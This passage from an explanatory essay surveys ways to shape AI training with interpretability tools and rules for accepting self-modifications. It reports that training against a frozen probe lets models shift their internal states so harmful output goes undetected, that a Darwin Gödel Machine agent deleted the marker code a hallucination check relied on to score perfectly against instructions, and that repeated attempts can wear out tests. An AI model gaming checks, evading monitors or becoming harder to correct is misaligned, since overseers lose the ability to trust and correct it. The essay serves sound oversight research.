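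Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, argues that such an intervention has to be extremely robust if a model can do well on its training data only by getting around it. If the model can also do well in a way the developers are happy with, the intervention only has to make that way easier than the unwanted one. The pirate texts are an example of the first, more difficult case, because a model can't predict pirate words accurately without producing something like pirate speech.

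### Goodfire's proposal

Goodfire calls its alternative "intentional design". A program would split each gradient into named features. A user who complains about the pirate speech could then decide which features the model should learn from, or a language model could decide by checking every training example against a written constitution. An algorithm would then adjust the update so that the model learns the arithmetic but not the pirate speech. Goodfire also suggests using pirate texts in reverse to remove pirate speech from a model that already has it.

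The essay doesn't disclose the algorithm that makes the selection, and this step has to succeed where blocking fails. Goodfire says only that such algorithms exist, that they follow a principle of "not fighting backprop" (backpropagation is the procedure that computes gradients), and that training has not got around them in its experiments so far. It also says its present techniques can shape relatively simple behaviours. The essay reports no figures for any of this, and Goodfire has a commercial interest in the idea that interpretability belongs in training. An overseer should see the method and its results before accepting "we used intentional design" as evidence about an update.

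### Earlier methods that avoid the conflict

Goodfire names several earlier methods as inspirations, and their workings are public. Preventative steering, from Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), handles the pirate problem by supplying the unwanted trait during training. Researchers find a vector v for the trait by comparing internal states when the model shows it and when it doesn't. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, gives the formula. At one layer, for every token of the training text,

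h ← h + αv

In the two-number example, the developers would add 1 to x throughout training. The tendency s is then already high enough to fit the pirate texts, so the gradient doesn't change x or y. After training, the developers stop adding the vector and the model talks normally again. Anthropic compares this method to a vaccine.

Anthropic tested the method on two models with 7 and 8 billion weights, using training data that would otherwise have made them malicious, flattering or prone to making things up. The models kept their good behaviour, and their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, dropped little or not at all. Subtracting the vector after training also suppressed the bad traits but made the models less capable.

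*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), a later audit, found an important side effect that MMLU had not detected. Steering against hallucination also reduced the success rate of harmful requests by 39 to 85 percentage points on all three models tested, a much larger effect than the reduction in hallucination itself. Steering against flattery caused small shifts, whose direction depended on the model and the safety benchmark. Although the drop in compliance with harmful requests may seem desirable, it was a large unintended change in behaviour, which the method is meant to prevent.

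Concept ablation fine-tuning removes chosen concepts from the model's internal states during training, so the model has to fit the data without them. Unlike blocking part of the gradient, this makes the concepts unavailable during the computation itself. Nanda, who worked on the method, says it "seems to somewhat work".

*Gradient Routing* (2024) controls where a model learns something instead of whether it learns it. In its simplest form, the training program multiplies each weight's gradient by a mask that depends on the data:

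θⱼ ← θⱼ − η mⱼ(x) ∂L/∂θⱼ

If mⱼ(x) is 0, training on example x can't change weight j through this step. The pharmacy could direct all updates from leaflets about controlled drugs to one block of weights, so overseers would have fewer weights to inspect. But the masks need labels, so someone has to identify those leaflets before training starts. Like RECAP, this method doesn't help when the model learns something nobody anticipated.

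### Penalising drift in a language model's features

When developers don't know which unwanted lessons to expect, they can penalise changes to every feature that the new material doesn't seem to need. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue et al., 2026) applies this method to continual learning, in which a model trains on one task after another and should keep its earlier skills.

Their method runs the new training data through the original model and a frozen SAE, and gives each feature a relevance score mᵢ from 0 to 1 for how much the task uses it. The protection score is pᵢ = 1 − mᵢ. During training, the program measures each feature's drift, δᵢ, which is the average size of its change from the original model. The full objective is

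L = L_task + βL_protect + αL_guide

L_protect = (1/F) Σ pᵢ max(0, δᵢ − ε_s)²

L_guide = (1/F) Σ max(0, ε_p mᵢ − δᵢ)²

F is the number of features. The protection term lets each feature drift by up to ε_s without penalty. If ε_s is 0.1, an irrelevant feature that drifts by 0.08 adds nothing to the term, while one that drifts by 0.3 adds 0.2² = 0.04 before averaging. The guide term penalises relevant features that barely change, because otherwise a model that learned nothing would satisfy the protection term.

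This version stores no data from earlier tasks. A second version, called replay, keeps the internal states for 200 training texts from each earlier task. It penalises any feature whose value on those texts changes by more than one standard deviation.

Ning and colleagues compared both versions with other methods. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. SAE-FD trains the model to reproduce its stored feature values, and O-LoRA gives each task its own small set of added weights. The table shows average performance over all tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1, after training on the last task, with the standard deviation over three runs. TRACE has eight varied tasks and MedCL has ten biomedical ones.

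| Method | TRACE, Gemma-2 9B | TRACE, Llama-3.1 8B | MedCL, Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.379 ± 0.032 | 0.556 ± 0.015 | 0.482 ± 0.010 |
| EWC | 0.524 ± 0.016 | 0.564 ± 0.002 | 0.477 ± 0.021 |
| SAE penalty, no stored data | 0.539 ± 0.015 | 0.575 ± 0.006 | 0.501 ± 0.023 |
| SAE-FD | 0.565 ± 0.025 | 0.597 ± 0.008 | 0.519 ± 0.015 |
| SAE penalty with replay | 0.559 ± 0.009 | 0.601 ± 0.004 | 0.620 ± 0.009 |
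| O-LoRA | 0.627 ± 0.008 | 0.602 ± 0.005 | 0.509 ± 0.011 |

Protection clearly helps on TRACE with Gemma, but the case for using SAE features instead of weights is weaker. Without stored data, the SAE penalty beats EWC by only 0.015 in that setting, about one standard deviation. It also scores below O-LoRA on TRACE with both models. The replay version has a much larger lead on MedCL, where it scores 0.101 above SAE-FD and 0.111 above O-LoRA.

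The SAE penalty without stored data keeps only 197 KB for each task, plus one SAE dictionary that all tasks share, while EWC keeps 6.5 GB for each task. Training steps took 1.88 seconds with the SAE penalty, compared with 1.70 without protection. A pharmacy that retrains nightly using O-LoRA would have 365 sets of added weights to store after a year.

Ning and colleagues also measured how imprecise it is to protect weights. Protecting the neurons that mattered for one task restricted another task's features 91–96% as much as the first task's own features. Protecting SAE features instead reduced this figure to 43–61%. This matters to an overseer who wants to let a model learn new material while keeping something specific unchanged.

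All of these scores measure whether the model keeps its skills. Nobody tested whether the penalty preserves refusals, warnings or honesty. An overseer could in principle set pᵢ to 1 for features linked to those behaviours, but the version without stored data measures drift only on the new training text. If tonight's leaflets concern blood pressure in adults, the "child" feature may stay inactive on all of them. Its drift, and therefore the penalty, would be zero even if the update had changed how the model responds to questions about children. The pharmacy would be better off using the replay version with a fixed set of stored questions, including some about children.

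### The same idea in an image model

*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tests a related penalty on CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Fine-tuning CLIP on labelled photographs makes it better at classifying similar photographs, but often worse at classifying sketches or unusual views of the same objects.

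Their penalty has two parts. Let Δr be the change in the model's final internal state for an image, Δs the change in its SAE features, and D the matrix that turns features back into an internal state. The penalty is

λ₁‖Δr − DΔs‖² + λ₂(1/p) Σ |s_k|

where p is the number of features and the sum covers only features that were inactive on that image in the original model. The first part discourages changes that the SAE can't describe, which addresses a gap in Ning and colleagues' version without stored data, since that one measures only feature values. The second part discourages new features, but the model may strengthen or weaken the old ones freely.

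For example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner. Its schooner feature was the strongest, followed by a pirate ship feature. Fine-tuning with the penalty reversed their order and corrected the classification, though the schooner feature remained active.

The baselines included ordinary fine-tuning, WiSE-FT (which averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned models) and an L2 penalty, λ‖Δr‖², which limits the overall change without using an SAE. In the table, "shifted images" is average accuracy on four altered versions of ImageNet. "Features kept" is the share of the original SAE features that the new version still uses. The last column is the share of variation in the internal states that the original SAE does not explain. A value above 1 means using the SAE is worse than having no reconstruction.

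| Version | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Shifted images (%) | Features kept | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 0.19 | 1.28 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 0.43 | 0.65 |
| L2 penalty | 82.8 | 64.5 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| SAE penalty | 82.9 | 64.6 | 0.78 | 0.25 |

The SAE penalty beat StarFT, the strongest of the methods that also train CLIP's text side, by 0.2 points on shifted images. But the plain L2 penalty gets almost all of the benefit, and Morelli and colleagues call the SAE penalty's gain over it marginal. That gain was larger on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs that the original CLIP classified badly. The SAE penalty scored 38.1 on shifted images there, though with a standard deviation of 1.6, compared with 34.7 for L2. The two methods tied on satellite images.

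The last column may matter more for oversight than the accuracy. The original SAE was useless after ordinary fine-tuning, but it worked nearly as well as before after fine-tuning with either penalty. Limiting each update can therefore keep a tool for reading the model valid for longer, and a simple penalty on the size of the change might be enough. Morelli and colleagues fine-tuned an image model once per dataset, so it is unknown whether this would hold over hundreds of updates to a language model.

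### Training against a probe

Penalties on drift only keep a model near its earlier state. Developers can move it towards better behaviour by including a probe's score in the training objective. If the probe detects harmful text, for example, training could push the probe's score down.

In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, researchers from ETH Zurich and Tübingen tested this on two models that comply with harmful requests. One was a version of Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse, and the other was Mistral 7B, whose developers had not trained it to refuse. At each of 50 steps, the model wrote answers, a probe scored the internal states behind them, and the training program adjusted the model to reduce

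L = mean of max(0, 1 + z) + βL_KL

where z = w·h + b is the probe's score for a token, and a score above 0 means "harmful". L_KL penalises changes to the model's answers on ordinary requests.

When the researchers froze the probe, the probe loss fell to zero, but the models went on giving harmful answers. The models' internal states had shifted together across the probe's fixed boundary. For example, suppose harmful text scores 1 on average and harmless text −1. If training subtracts 2 from every score, harmful text moves to −1 and harmless text to −3. The probe then flags nothing and the loss for a typical harmful token is max(0, 1 − 1) = 0, yet the two kinds of text are as far apart as before. Ordinary fine-tuning can cause the same shift in scores by accident, but here the objective rewards it.

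The researchers then tried updating the probe after every step of training, using the same labelled texts but the model's current internal states. In the example, the boundary would move to −2 along with the states, so a uniform shift would no longer reduce the loss. They also tried discarding the probe each time and fitting a new one. The table gives results for a single linear probe. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1, and the last two columns show how well a fresh probe could separate harmful from harmless text after training.

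| Probe used in training | Harmful answers | Fresh probe AUC, Mistral | Fresh probe AUC, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | Frequent | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Harmfulness stayed above 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated after each step | Much less harmful | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Replaced after each step | Similar to updating | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Updating the probe also made Qwen3-14B more honest. On prompts that pressured it to contradict its stated beliefs, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several used together. Its performance on general benchmarks held steady.

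Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of the retrained models' answers to harmful prompts, so the lower harmfulness scores don't mean that the models learned to refuse. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the retrained Llama defined a "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Many other answers were broken text, especially from Mistral. The probe's score identifies what to avoid without defining a good answer. A pharmacy that trained its model against a "missing warning" probe might likewise get answers that dodge the question. The honesty results didn't have this problem, and those answers stayed coherent.

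### A frozen probe and a frozen copy

Goodfire reports that a probe can supply the training signal without updates. Its published evidence is *Features as Rewards* (2026), in which Prasad, Watts and colleagues used probes to reduce hallucinations (false claims) in Gemma-3-12B.

1. The model writes a long factual answer. One probe finds the specific claims in it, and another estimates whether each is a hallucination.
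2. When a claim looks doubtful, the model decides whether to keep, withdraw or correct it, and writes a response.
3. Reward probes estimate whether the response fixed the problem. Reinforcement learning makes well-scored responses more likely.

This seems to contradict the September experiment, in which a frozen probe failed. But the word "frozen" covers different things in the two set-ups. Write y for the text and h_θ(y) for the internal states of the model in training when it processes that text. In the September study, the frozen probe scored

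probe(h_θ(y))

The probe stayed the same but the states it read could change, so training could lower the score by shifting them. Prasad and colleagues also froze the model that the probe read. They gave the text to an unchanged copy of the original model and scored

probe(h_base(y))

The model in training can affect this score only through the text it writes, not by shifting its own internal states. It could still learn to write text that the frozen copy scores incorrectly, so Prasad and colleagues also used the original model to score whether each response was readable and on topic, and multiplied the reward by those scores. Reinforcement learning uses the probe's score without passing gradients through the probe, which gives training less information about how to fool it.

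After training, the reward probes worked essentially as well on the new model's states as on the original's, though this test used only one training run. The two studies also differ in the behaviour, the models, the kind of probe and the training method, so comparing them can't show that the frozen copy alone explains the different outcomes.

The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, but only 10 points of it come from the trained model making fewer false claims by itself. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer while the model is still writing it, which reduces false claims in the rest of the answer, and 13 come from the corrections fixing errors. Each inserted correction was the best of 32 attempts. Without the training, the original model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections.

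Still, the 10 points reflect a real change in the model, which made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4, compared with 63.6). Scores on most standard benchmarks barely changed, although MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. The probes were also about 90 times cheaper than the alternative, a larger model with web search. But at the threshold used in testing, the monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations when corrections went into the answer.

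The pharmacy could adopt the frozen-copy design by keeping the version of its model that people have examined. Over time, though, the nightly updates would train the current model on medicines that were absent from the old copy's training data. Because the probe reads the old copy's representation of what is true, it might give low scores to correct statements about these new medicines. The pharmacy would eventually need to examine and freeze a newer copy.

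### Whether a training tool can still be a test

Suppose the pharmacy trains its model against a probe for dangerous advice, and the probe then finds none. The model may have improved, or it may have changed in a way the probe can't detect. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safe advice than it would have been before training, because the model was trained to produce low scores.

For this reason, some AI safety researchers call the use of interpretability in training "the most forbidden technique". They want to reserve interpretability as a test set for checking finished models. In a reply to Nanda's post, one commenter argues that if developers train directly on internal states and the signs of bad behaviour disappear, the obvious possibility is that the model now hides them. The commenter also fears that companies will adopt any useful technique unless someone has already proved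 that it damages oversight.

Nanda thinks the question is empirical and that researchers should study it. Interpretability includes several tools, so if training defeats linear probes, more complex probes or activation oracles might still work. Nanda also doubts that current tools are reliable enough to serve as an important test. If they aren't, less is lost if training defeats them.

Nanda did expect it to be especially risky to retrain the probe regularly during training. A frozen probe might fail, but developers could probably fit a new one afterwards, whereas repeated retraining would push the model to become unreadable to any probe. The evidence so far goes against this prediction. In the September study, fresh linear probes were about as accurate after such training as before.

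That result is encouraging but not conclusive. Training lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, which is far less optimization pressure than a system would apply by training against its probes every night for a year. Replacing the probe each time also made some later layers harder to read. The honesty probes performed much worse on the pressure prompts used to measure honesty than on examples like those used in training. Their AUC was 0.98–0.99 on the training distribution, but on the pressure prompts it was only 0.73 for the original model and 0.69–0.72 after training. An overseer who relied on the first figure would overestimate how well the probes work on the pressure prompts.

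As a remedy, Goodfire suggests using one set of tools for training and a different set for testing. Training requires fast tools, such as SAEs and similar methods. Testing happens once per release, so it can use slower tools, such as activation oracles or AI agents that investigate a model at length. Goodfire acknowledges that this proposal is hypothetical and needs extensive testing. It also notes that many interpretability tools share assumptions about how models represent information, so a change that defeats one could defeat others.

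Two tools with different names can still fail in the same way. If the pharmacy trains against a linear probe and tests with an SAE that reads nearly the same direction at the same layer, a shift in that direction could make both readings wrong. Two probes fitted to the same mislabelled questions would share the same errors. A better test would use a different method, different layers and newly labelled questions, and would also check the model's actual answers. Checking the answers matters because a tool that only measured harmfulness would not have flagged the September models' fajita recipes and broken text.

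A system that keeps modifying itself can also wear out a test without ever using it in a gradient. Suppose the testing tools miss a harmful update 5% of the time. If the system discards each rejected update and tries again, and its attempts are all harmful but otherwise independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

Repeated attempts make the test part of the selection process, even if the training program has no access to the tools. The pharmacy would therefore have to record rejected updates as well as accepted ones, limit the number of attempts each night, and regularly replace its held-out test questions.

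## Setting the rule for accepting a modification

An acceptance rule is the test a modified system must pass before it replaces the current one. A rule that is too loose will let through useless or harmful changes once the system has made enough attempts, while one that is too strict will stop the system from improving. Proposed rules range from requiring a mathematical proof to checking little more than whether the new version still runs.

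### Proof: the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of its initial code interacts with the outside world, and another searches for proofs. The program also has axioms, or statements assumed to be true, about its hardware, code, environment and goal. The goal is a utility function u, such as the total reward expected over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

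1. The proof searcher generates rewriting programs together with attempted proofs about them.
2. It looks for a proof that u(run this rewriting program now) > u(carry on with the present code).
3. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewriting program, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

If the machine keeps its present code, it continues searching for better rewrites. The proof therefore also shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for another, and it accounts for how this rewrite affects all later ones. The machine only has to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the time the change takes.

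The proof shows only that a modification serves the goal the designers wrote down. If the pharmacy defined utility as the number of questions answered per day, the machine might correctly prove that it should leave out warnings, because shorter answers take less time. It could replace its utility function only with one that is provably better according to the old one, so a mistake in the original goal would tend to persist. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment that gives the most reward for repeating one simple action as fast as possible, where the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

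Nobody seems to have built a full Gödel machine that improves a modern AI system, mainly because nobody can write the axioms. The pharmacy's axioms would have to describe what customers will ask, how they will act on the answers and how billions of weights affect each answer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider it impossible in practice, without restrictive assumptions, to prove that a modification is beneficial. They point out that an extra tool may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on how its model was trained. A faster theorem prover wouldn't supply the missing axioms. Any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic also has true statements it can't prove, so the machine would have to pass up a real improvement if it couldn't prove the benefit.

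A proof can also fail to protect a real system. In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) notes that the formal description may not match reality, and that the people or software checking the proof can make mistakes. Bukatin therefore also recommends testing, monitoring, and introducing a change in only a few running copies at first.

### Benchmarks: the Darwin Gödel Machine

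Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with experiments. Their Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold and keeps an archive of versions. The archive starts with one version.

1. A fixed program picks a parent from the archive. It favours versions with high scores and few descendants, but every version has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code.
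3. The new version attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
4. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A new version can therefore score worse than its parent and still be kept. The scores only influence which versions have descendants. After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

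The lineage of the best SWE-bench version included two drops in score, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have ended it before that version was produced. This is a good argument for a loose rule while a system is searching in a sandbox, where its versions can't affect anyone, but not for versions that customers use. The pharmacy could keep an archive of experimental versions and still demand much stronger evidence before one of them answers questions about medicines.

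A modification can also score well without fixing the problem the test was meant to measure. In another run, Zhang and colleagues wanted to stop the agent from making up the results of tools it had never called. Their logging code added special markers to real tool calls, and a hidden program checked whether the model had imitated the markers in its own text. After two modifications, one version got a perfect score by removing the code that added the markers, although it had been instructed to leave them alone. The agent had no access to the checking program, but it could edit the code that produced the markers. Overseers therefore have to protect the evidence a test uses as well as the test itself.

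### Why repeated testing lets useless changes through

Useless changes sometimes pass by luck even on a benchmark nothing has tampered with, just as a harmful update can get past an imperfect test after repeated attempts. If the pharmacy independently tests 20 useless edits, with a 5% chance of wrongly accepting each, the chance of accepting at least one is again about 64%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25% for each edit reduces that chance to 1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9%. Even if the tests aren't independent, it can't exceed 20 × 0.25% = 5%, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

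Many self-improving agents set no error rate and keep any change that raises their score on a small set of questions. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the effect of this by repeatedly editing a small model's prompt. The starting prompt contained one harmful instruction. Removing it was a real improvement, while the other proposed edits were mostly noise. Each acceptance rule used the same 40 maths problems for every edit, and ZayxShawn checked accepted edits on 120 others. The table shows averages over five runs.

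| Model size (weights) | Acceptance rule | Edits accepted per run | Accepted edits that didn't help | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Keep if the score rose | 3.4 | 42% | 57 |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 |
| 3 billion | Keep if the score rose | 3.0 | 30% | 54 ± 30 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 ± 4 |

PACE compares both versions on the same problems and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. It treats the rest as bets, starting with a stake of 1 and multiplying it by 1.5 when only the new version is right and by 0.5 when only the old one is. If the edit is useless, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average multiplier is 1 and the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. PACE accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row (1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6) or a longer run of mixed results. It can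 check the stake after every problem without raising the error rate and stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of problems did just as well as PACE in the table, where the real improvement was very large. When ZayxShawn made the harmful instruction milder, PACE gained 14 points and the looser rule gained 18, although 17% of the looser rule's accepted edits were harmful. PACE also limits the error only for each individual decision, so a system that proposes one useless edit every night for a year would get 365 chances to pass.

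### An error budget for the whole run

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, limit the chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement. The overseer chooses a total error budget δ, such as 5%, and gives each test a share of it, αₖ, so that

P(at least one wrong acceptance) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + … ≤ δ

If the number of tests is known, each can have an equal share of the error budget δ. If the run has no planned end, one option is to give test k a share of αₖ = δ/[k(k + 1)]. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The system can use old data to search for a promising candidate. The testing program then freezes the candidate, records the test's share of the budget, and compares the candidate with the current version on freshly drawn questions. A failed test still uses up its share, and restarting the program must not reset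 the count.

Smaller shares require more evidence. To detect an improvement of size μ with a chance β of missing it, a simple test described by Wu and colleagues needs at most about

n = (2/μ²)(√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

The table applies this to a 5-percentage-point improvement, with a 20% chance of missing it and a 5% budget split equally.

| Tests planned | Share for each test | Questions per test |
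|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7,200 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 11,000 |
| 365 | 0.014% | 14,500 |

Planning for 365 tests instead of one only doubles the number of questions each test needs. But a year of nightly updates would need more than 5 million questions if every test used new ones. Better tests can need fewer questions. Alternatively, the pharmacy could draw questions at random from a fixed pool after freezing each candidate, but the guarantee would then cover accuracy only on that pool, not on customers' future questions.

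The experiments by Wu and colleagues give only limited support for the extra comparisons an error budget requires. In one simulation of 40 rounds, 76.5% of runs using a quick screening test accepted at least one change that didn't help. With the error budget, none of 2,000 runs did, but they used about nine times as many comparisons. A plain 5% test for each change also produced no errors, used fewer comparisons than the error budget and led to slightly better final performance.

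In four other simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with a wrong acceptance from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. Nearly all the wrong acceptances it prevented were of changes with no effect, and final performance was worse in all four simulations. One small but real improvement had a 29% chance of acceptance at a threshold of 5%, but less than a 5% chance at the threshold the budget allots to the tenth test. The budget makes most sense when a single wrong acceptance would do serious harm. If useless changes are harmless and overseers can reverse them, the budget may mostly block improvements.

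Wu and colleagues also tried the method on an image classifier. The method accepted an update that raised accuracy by 11.9 points on freshly drawn images. It rejected the next update, which had gained 0.4 points on the development images but nothing on the freshly drawn ones. This shows that the method can run on real updates to a network's weights, but two tests can't establish its error rate over a long run.

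### Deciding what counts as an improvement

An update can raise average accuracy and still remove a warning about children's doses, so the pharmacy needs separate requirements for the behaviours it wants to keep. *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BranchCert, a method for choosing among several candidates at once that allows such requirements. A candidate must improve on one group of tasks by a set amount without getting worse on others. The method either accepts a named candidate, finds that none is good enough, or runs out of budget, in which case the current version stays.

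BranchCert tests each candidate and the current version on the same tasks in random order, and stops when the verdict is clear. It can also use past scores to predict the remaining ones. On six recorded runs of a model rewriting its own prompt, BranchCert with these predictions reached a decision after 19.4% of the possible tests on average, with no wrong verdicts. Its guarantee covers only the chosen tasks, so if a modification dropped a warning that none of them required, BranchCert wouldn't detect the loss.

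Allowing even a small loss can be dangerous when updates are frequent. If the pharmacy tolerates a drop of 0.1 points in correct warnings each night, the total loss could reach 36.5 points after a year without any single update breaking the rule. Wu and colleagues cite earlier research on medical prediction models, where this kind of decline is called "bio-creep". The pharmacy should therefore compare each candidate with the version that people originally examined, as well as with yesterday's.

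Some systems also keep a record that makes later checks easier. According to *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), a system called AHE lists which failures an edit should fix and which new ones it might cause. Later tests can check these predictions, and AHE can undo the edit.

### Limiting the models a system can reach

All of these tests evaluate the candidates a system actually proposes. In *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) instead consider every model the system could turn itself into. They prove that standard guarantees about learning from data hold only if those models together have limited capacity.

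Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a family of models can label in every possible way. For example, the models in a family might all give a question the same score and label it "child" if the score is below a cut-off and "adult" otherwise, differing only in the cut-off. Moving the cut-off can give a single question either label. But no cut-off can label the lower-scoring of two questions "adult" and the higher-scoring one "child", so the capacity is 1.

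For a family with capacity K and m training examples, the guarantee is roughly

true error ≤ lowest error possible in the family + √(K/m)

leaving out constants and logarithms. It is called distribution-free because it holds whatever mix of questions customers ask, provided the training examples come from the same mix. A family with more capacity can fit more patterns that appear in the examples only by chance, so it needs more examples to rule them out.

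The theorem applies this to the union of all the families the system can reach. If the union has capacity K, the ordinary guarantee covers every model in it at once. If its capacity is infinite, then for any number of training examples, the system can reach models that fit them all but differ arbitrarily on other inputs, so no fixed amount of data is enough in every case.

Limiting the capacity of each family separately isn't enough. A family containing a single model has a capacity of 0, but 1,024 such families, whose models each label the same ten questions differently, can together produce all 2¹⁰ possible patterns. Their union therefore has a capacity of at least 10.

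The table shows what happens when a system with 100,000 training examples keeps doubling its capacity.

| Doublings | Capacity | Error term √(K/m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 25,600 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 102,400 | 1.01 |

An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee no longer limits it after ten doublings. Restoring the original error term would take about 102 million examples.

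Ordinary training changes the weights within a fixed architecture, so every model it can reach belongs to one family. Adding or widening layers can extend that family to models that no setting of the old weights could produce. A new architecture matters to the theorem only through the models it adds, so a redesign that only runs faster makes no difference to it. Expanding the system's memory or tools can also add models.

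A model can work well even when its guarantee is empty, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that modern networks often do far better than these worst-case guarantees predict. One standard limit on a simple network's capacity grows like W log W, where W is the number of weights. For 7 billion weights this is well over 100 billion, so the guarantee would be empty for the pharmacy's model even before it changed itself. The theorem is more useful as a warning about unlimited growth than as a way to calculate the error of a large language model.

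A system can also restrict its weights to a much smaller family. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, freezes the base model and allows changes only to a small adapter and the scaffold, each of which must pass a statistical test. Out of 52 software problems, the added mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one strong base model and from 29 to 34 with another. Sengupta notes that such tests can only select among behaviours the base model can already produce. The scaffold could still grow, so freezing the base doesn't by itself limit the capacity of the whole system.

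### Combining a capacity limit with a test

Wang, Dorchen and Jin turn the theorem into an acceptance rule called Two-Gate. A change must keep the model inside a family whose capacity is at most K, and it must also satisfy

test error of new version ≤ test error of old version − (2ε + τ)

The term ε, roughly √(K/n) for n test questions, allows for chance, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting. With high probability, every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. This guarantee covers the whole family at once. The pharmacy could therefore reuse the same test questions for any number of edits, but it would have to choose the family and the thresholds before looking at the results.

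With a capacity of 100 and 100,000 test questions, ε is about 0.03, so a new version must score more than 7 points better before the rule confirms a real improvement of 1 point. The rule also limits the total number of changes. If the error starts at 30% and the best model in the family has an error of 10%, the system can make at most 20 changes that each reduce the error by 1 point or more.

These results depend on several assumptions, some of which a self-modifying system is likely to break:

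- The training and test examples are independent and come from one unchanging source. The pharmacy's questions change with the flu season, and text the model writes for itself isn't an independent sample of them.
- Training finds the model in the family that fits the examples best. For neural networks, it may not.
- The system changes only one kind of component at a time. If it changes its architecture and its training method together, the capacity limit has to cover every combination it can reach.
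- The system can't alter the rule itself, or can alter it only in ways that keep the limit.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin also prove that a system can destroy its own ability to learn by repeatedly accepting changes, but they assume a goal that rewards extra capacity for its own sake, which seems unusual. A more realistic risk is a system that adds capacity whenever this raises its test score, with no limit on how often.

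### Testing whether a system can still be corrected

A modified model could pass every test of its present behaviour but be harder to correct later. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that overseers should test for this too. They call a system "teachable" if it can still absorb corrections after any modification it is allowed to make.

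They suggest three ways a system could lose this ability. Its internal states could stop representing an idea that the correction depends on, such as consent. Its training method could start giving corrections less weight than other feedback. Or its acceptance rule could reject the changes that would restore its ability to learn. None of these requires a system that wants to resist people. Ordinary networks can also gradually lose their ability to learn during long training, so evidence supports at least part of the concern.

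The proposal is to give the system a fixed amount of corrective training and measure how much it changes. The pharmacy could do this on a copy of its model:

1. Invent a medicine and write 200 examples that teach a rule about it, such as "never give this to children under six". An invented medicine ensures that the model doesn't already know the answer.
2. Write separate test questions that use different wording and require the model to apply the rule in new situations.
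3. Measure the copy's accuracy on these questions, train it on the 200 examples with a fixed training program, and measure again.
4. Do the same with the version that people originally examined, and compare the two gains.
5. Reject the update if the new version's gain has fallen below a limit set in advance. Delete the trained copies and use a different invented rule next time.

For example, if the correction raises the original version's accuracy from 20% to 80% but the modified version's only from 20% to 50%, the modification has halved the system's response to correction. The pharmacy should also check unrelated questions, because a model that changes all its answers after one correction isn't learning properly either. If the system controls its own training method or acceptance rule, the developers should repeat the test using those, since testing with a fixed training program wouldn't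 reveal a problem in them.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin ran a small test of this kind on an artificial classification task. They gave the same correction to a model that had stopped training at a set limit and to one that had continued well past it. The correction raised accuracy by 0.50 points in the first model and 0.44 in the second, with reported spreads of 0.39 and 0.33. They describe this as an 11.8% drop in the benefit of correction, but the difference is far smaller than the spread. The second model had also only trained for longer and hadn't modified itself. They present the study as an illustration, and it isn't good evidence that self-modification makes systems harder to correct.

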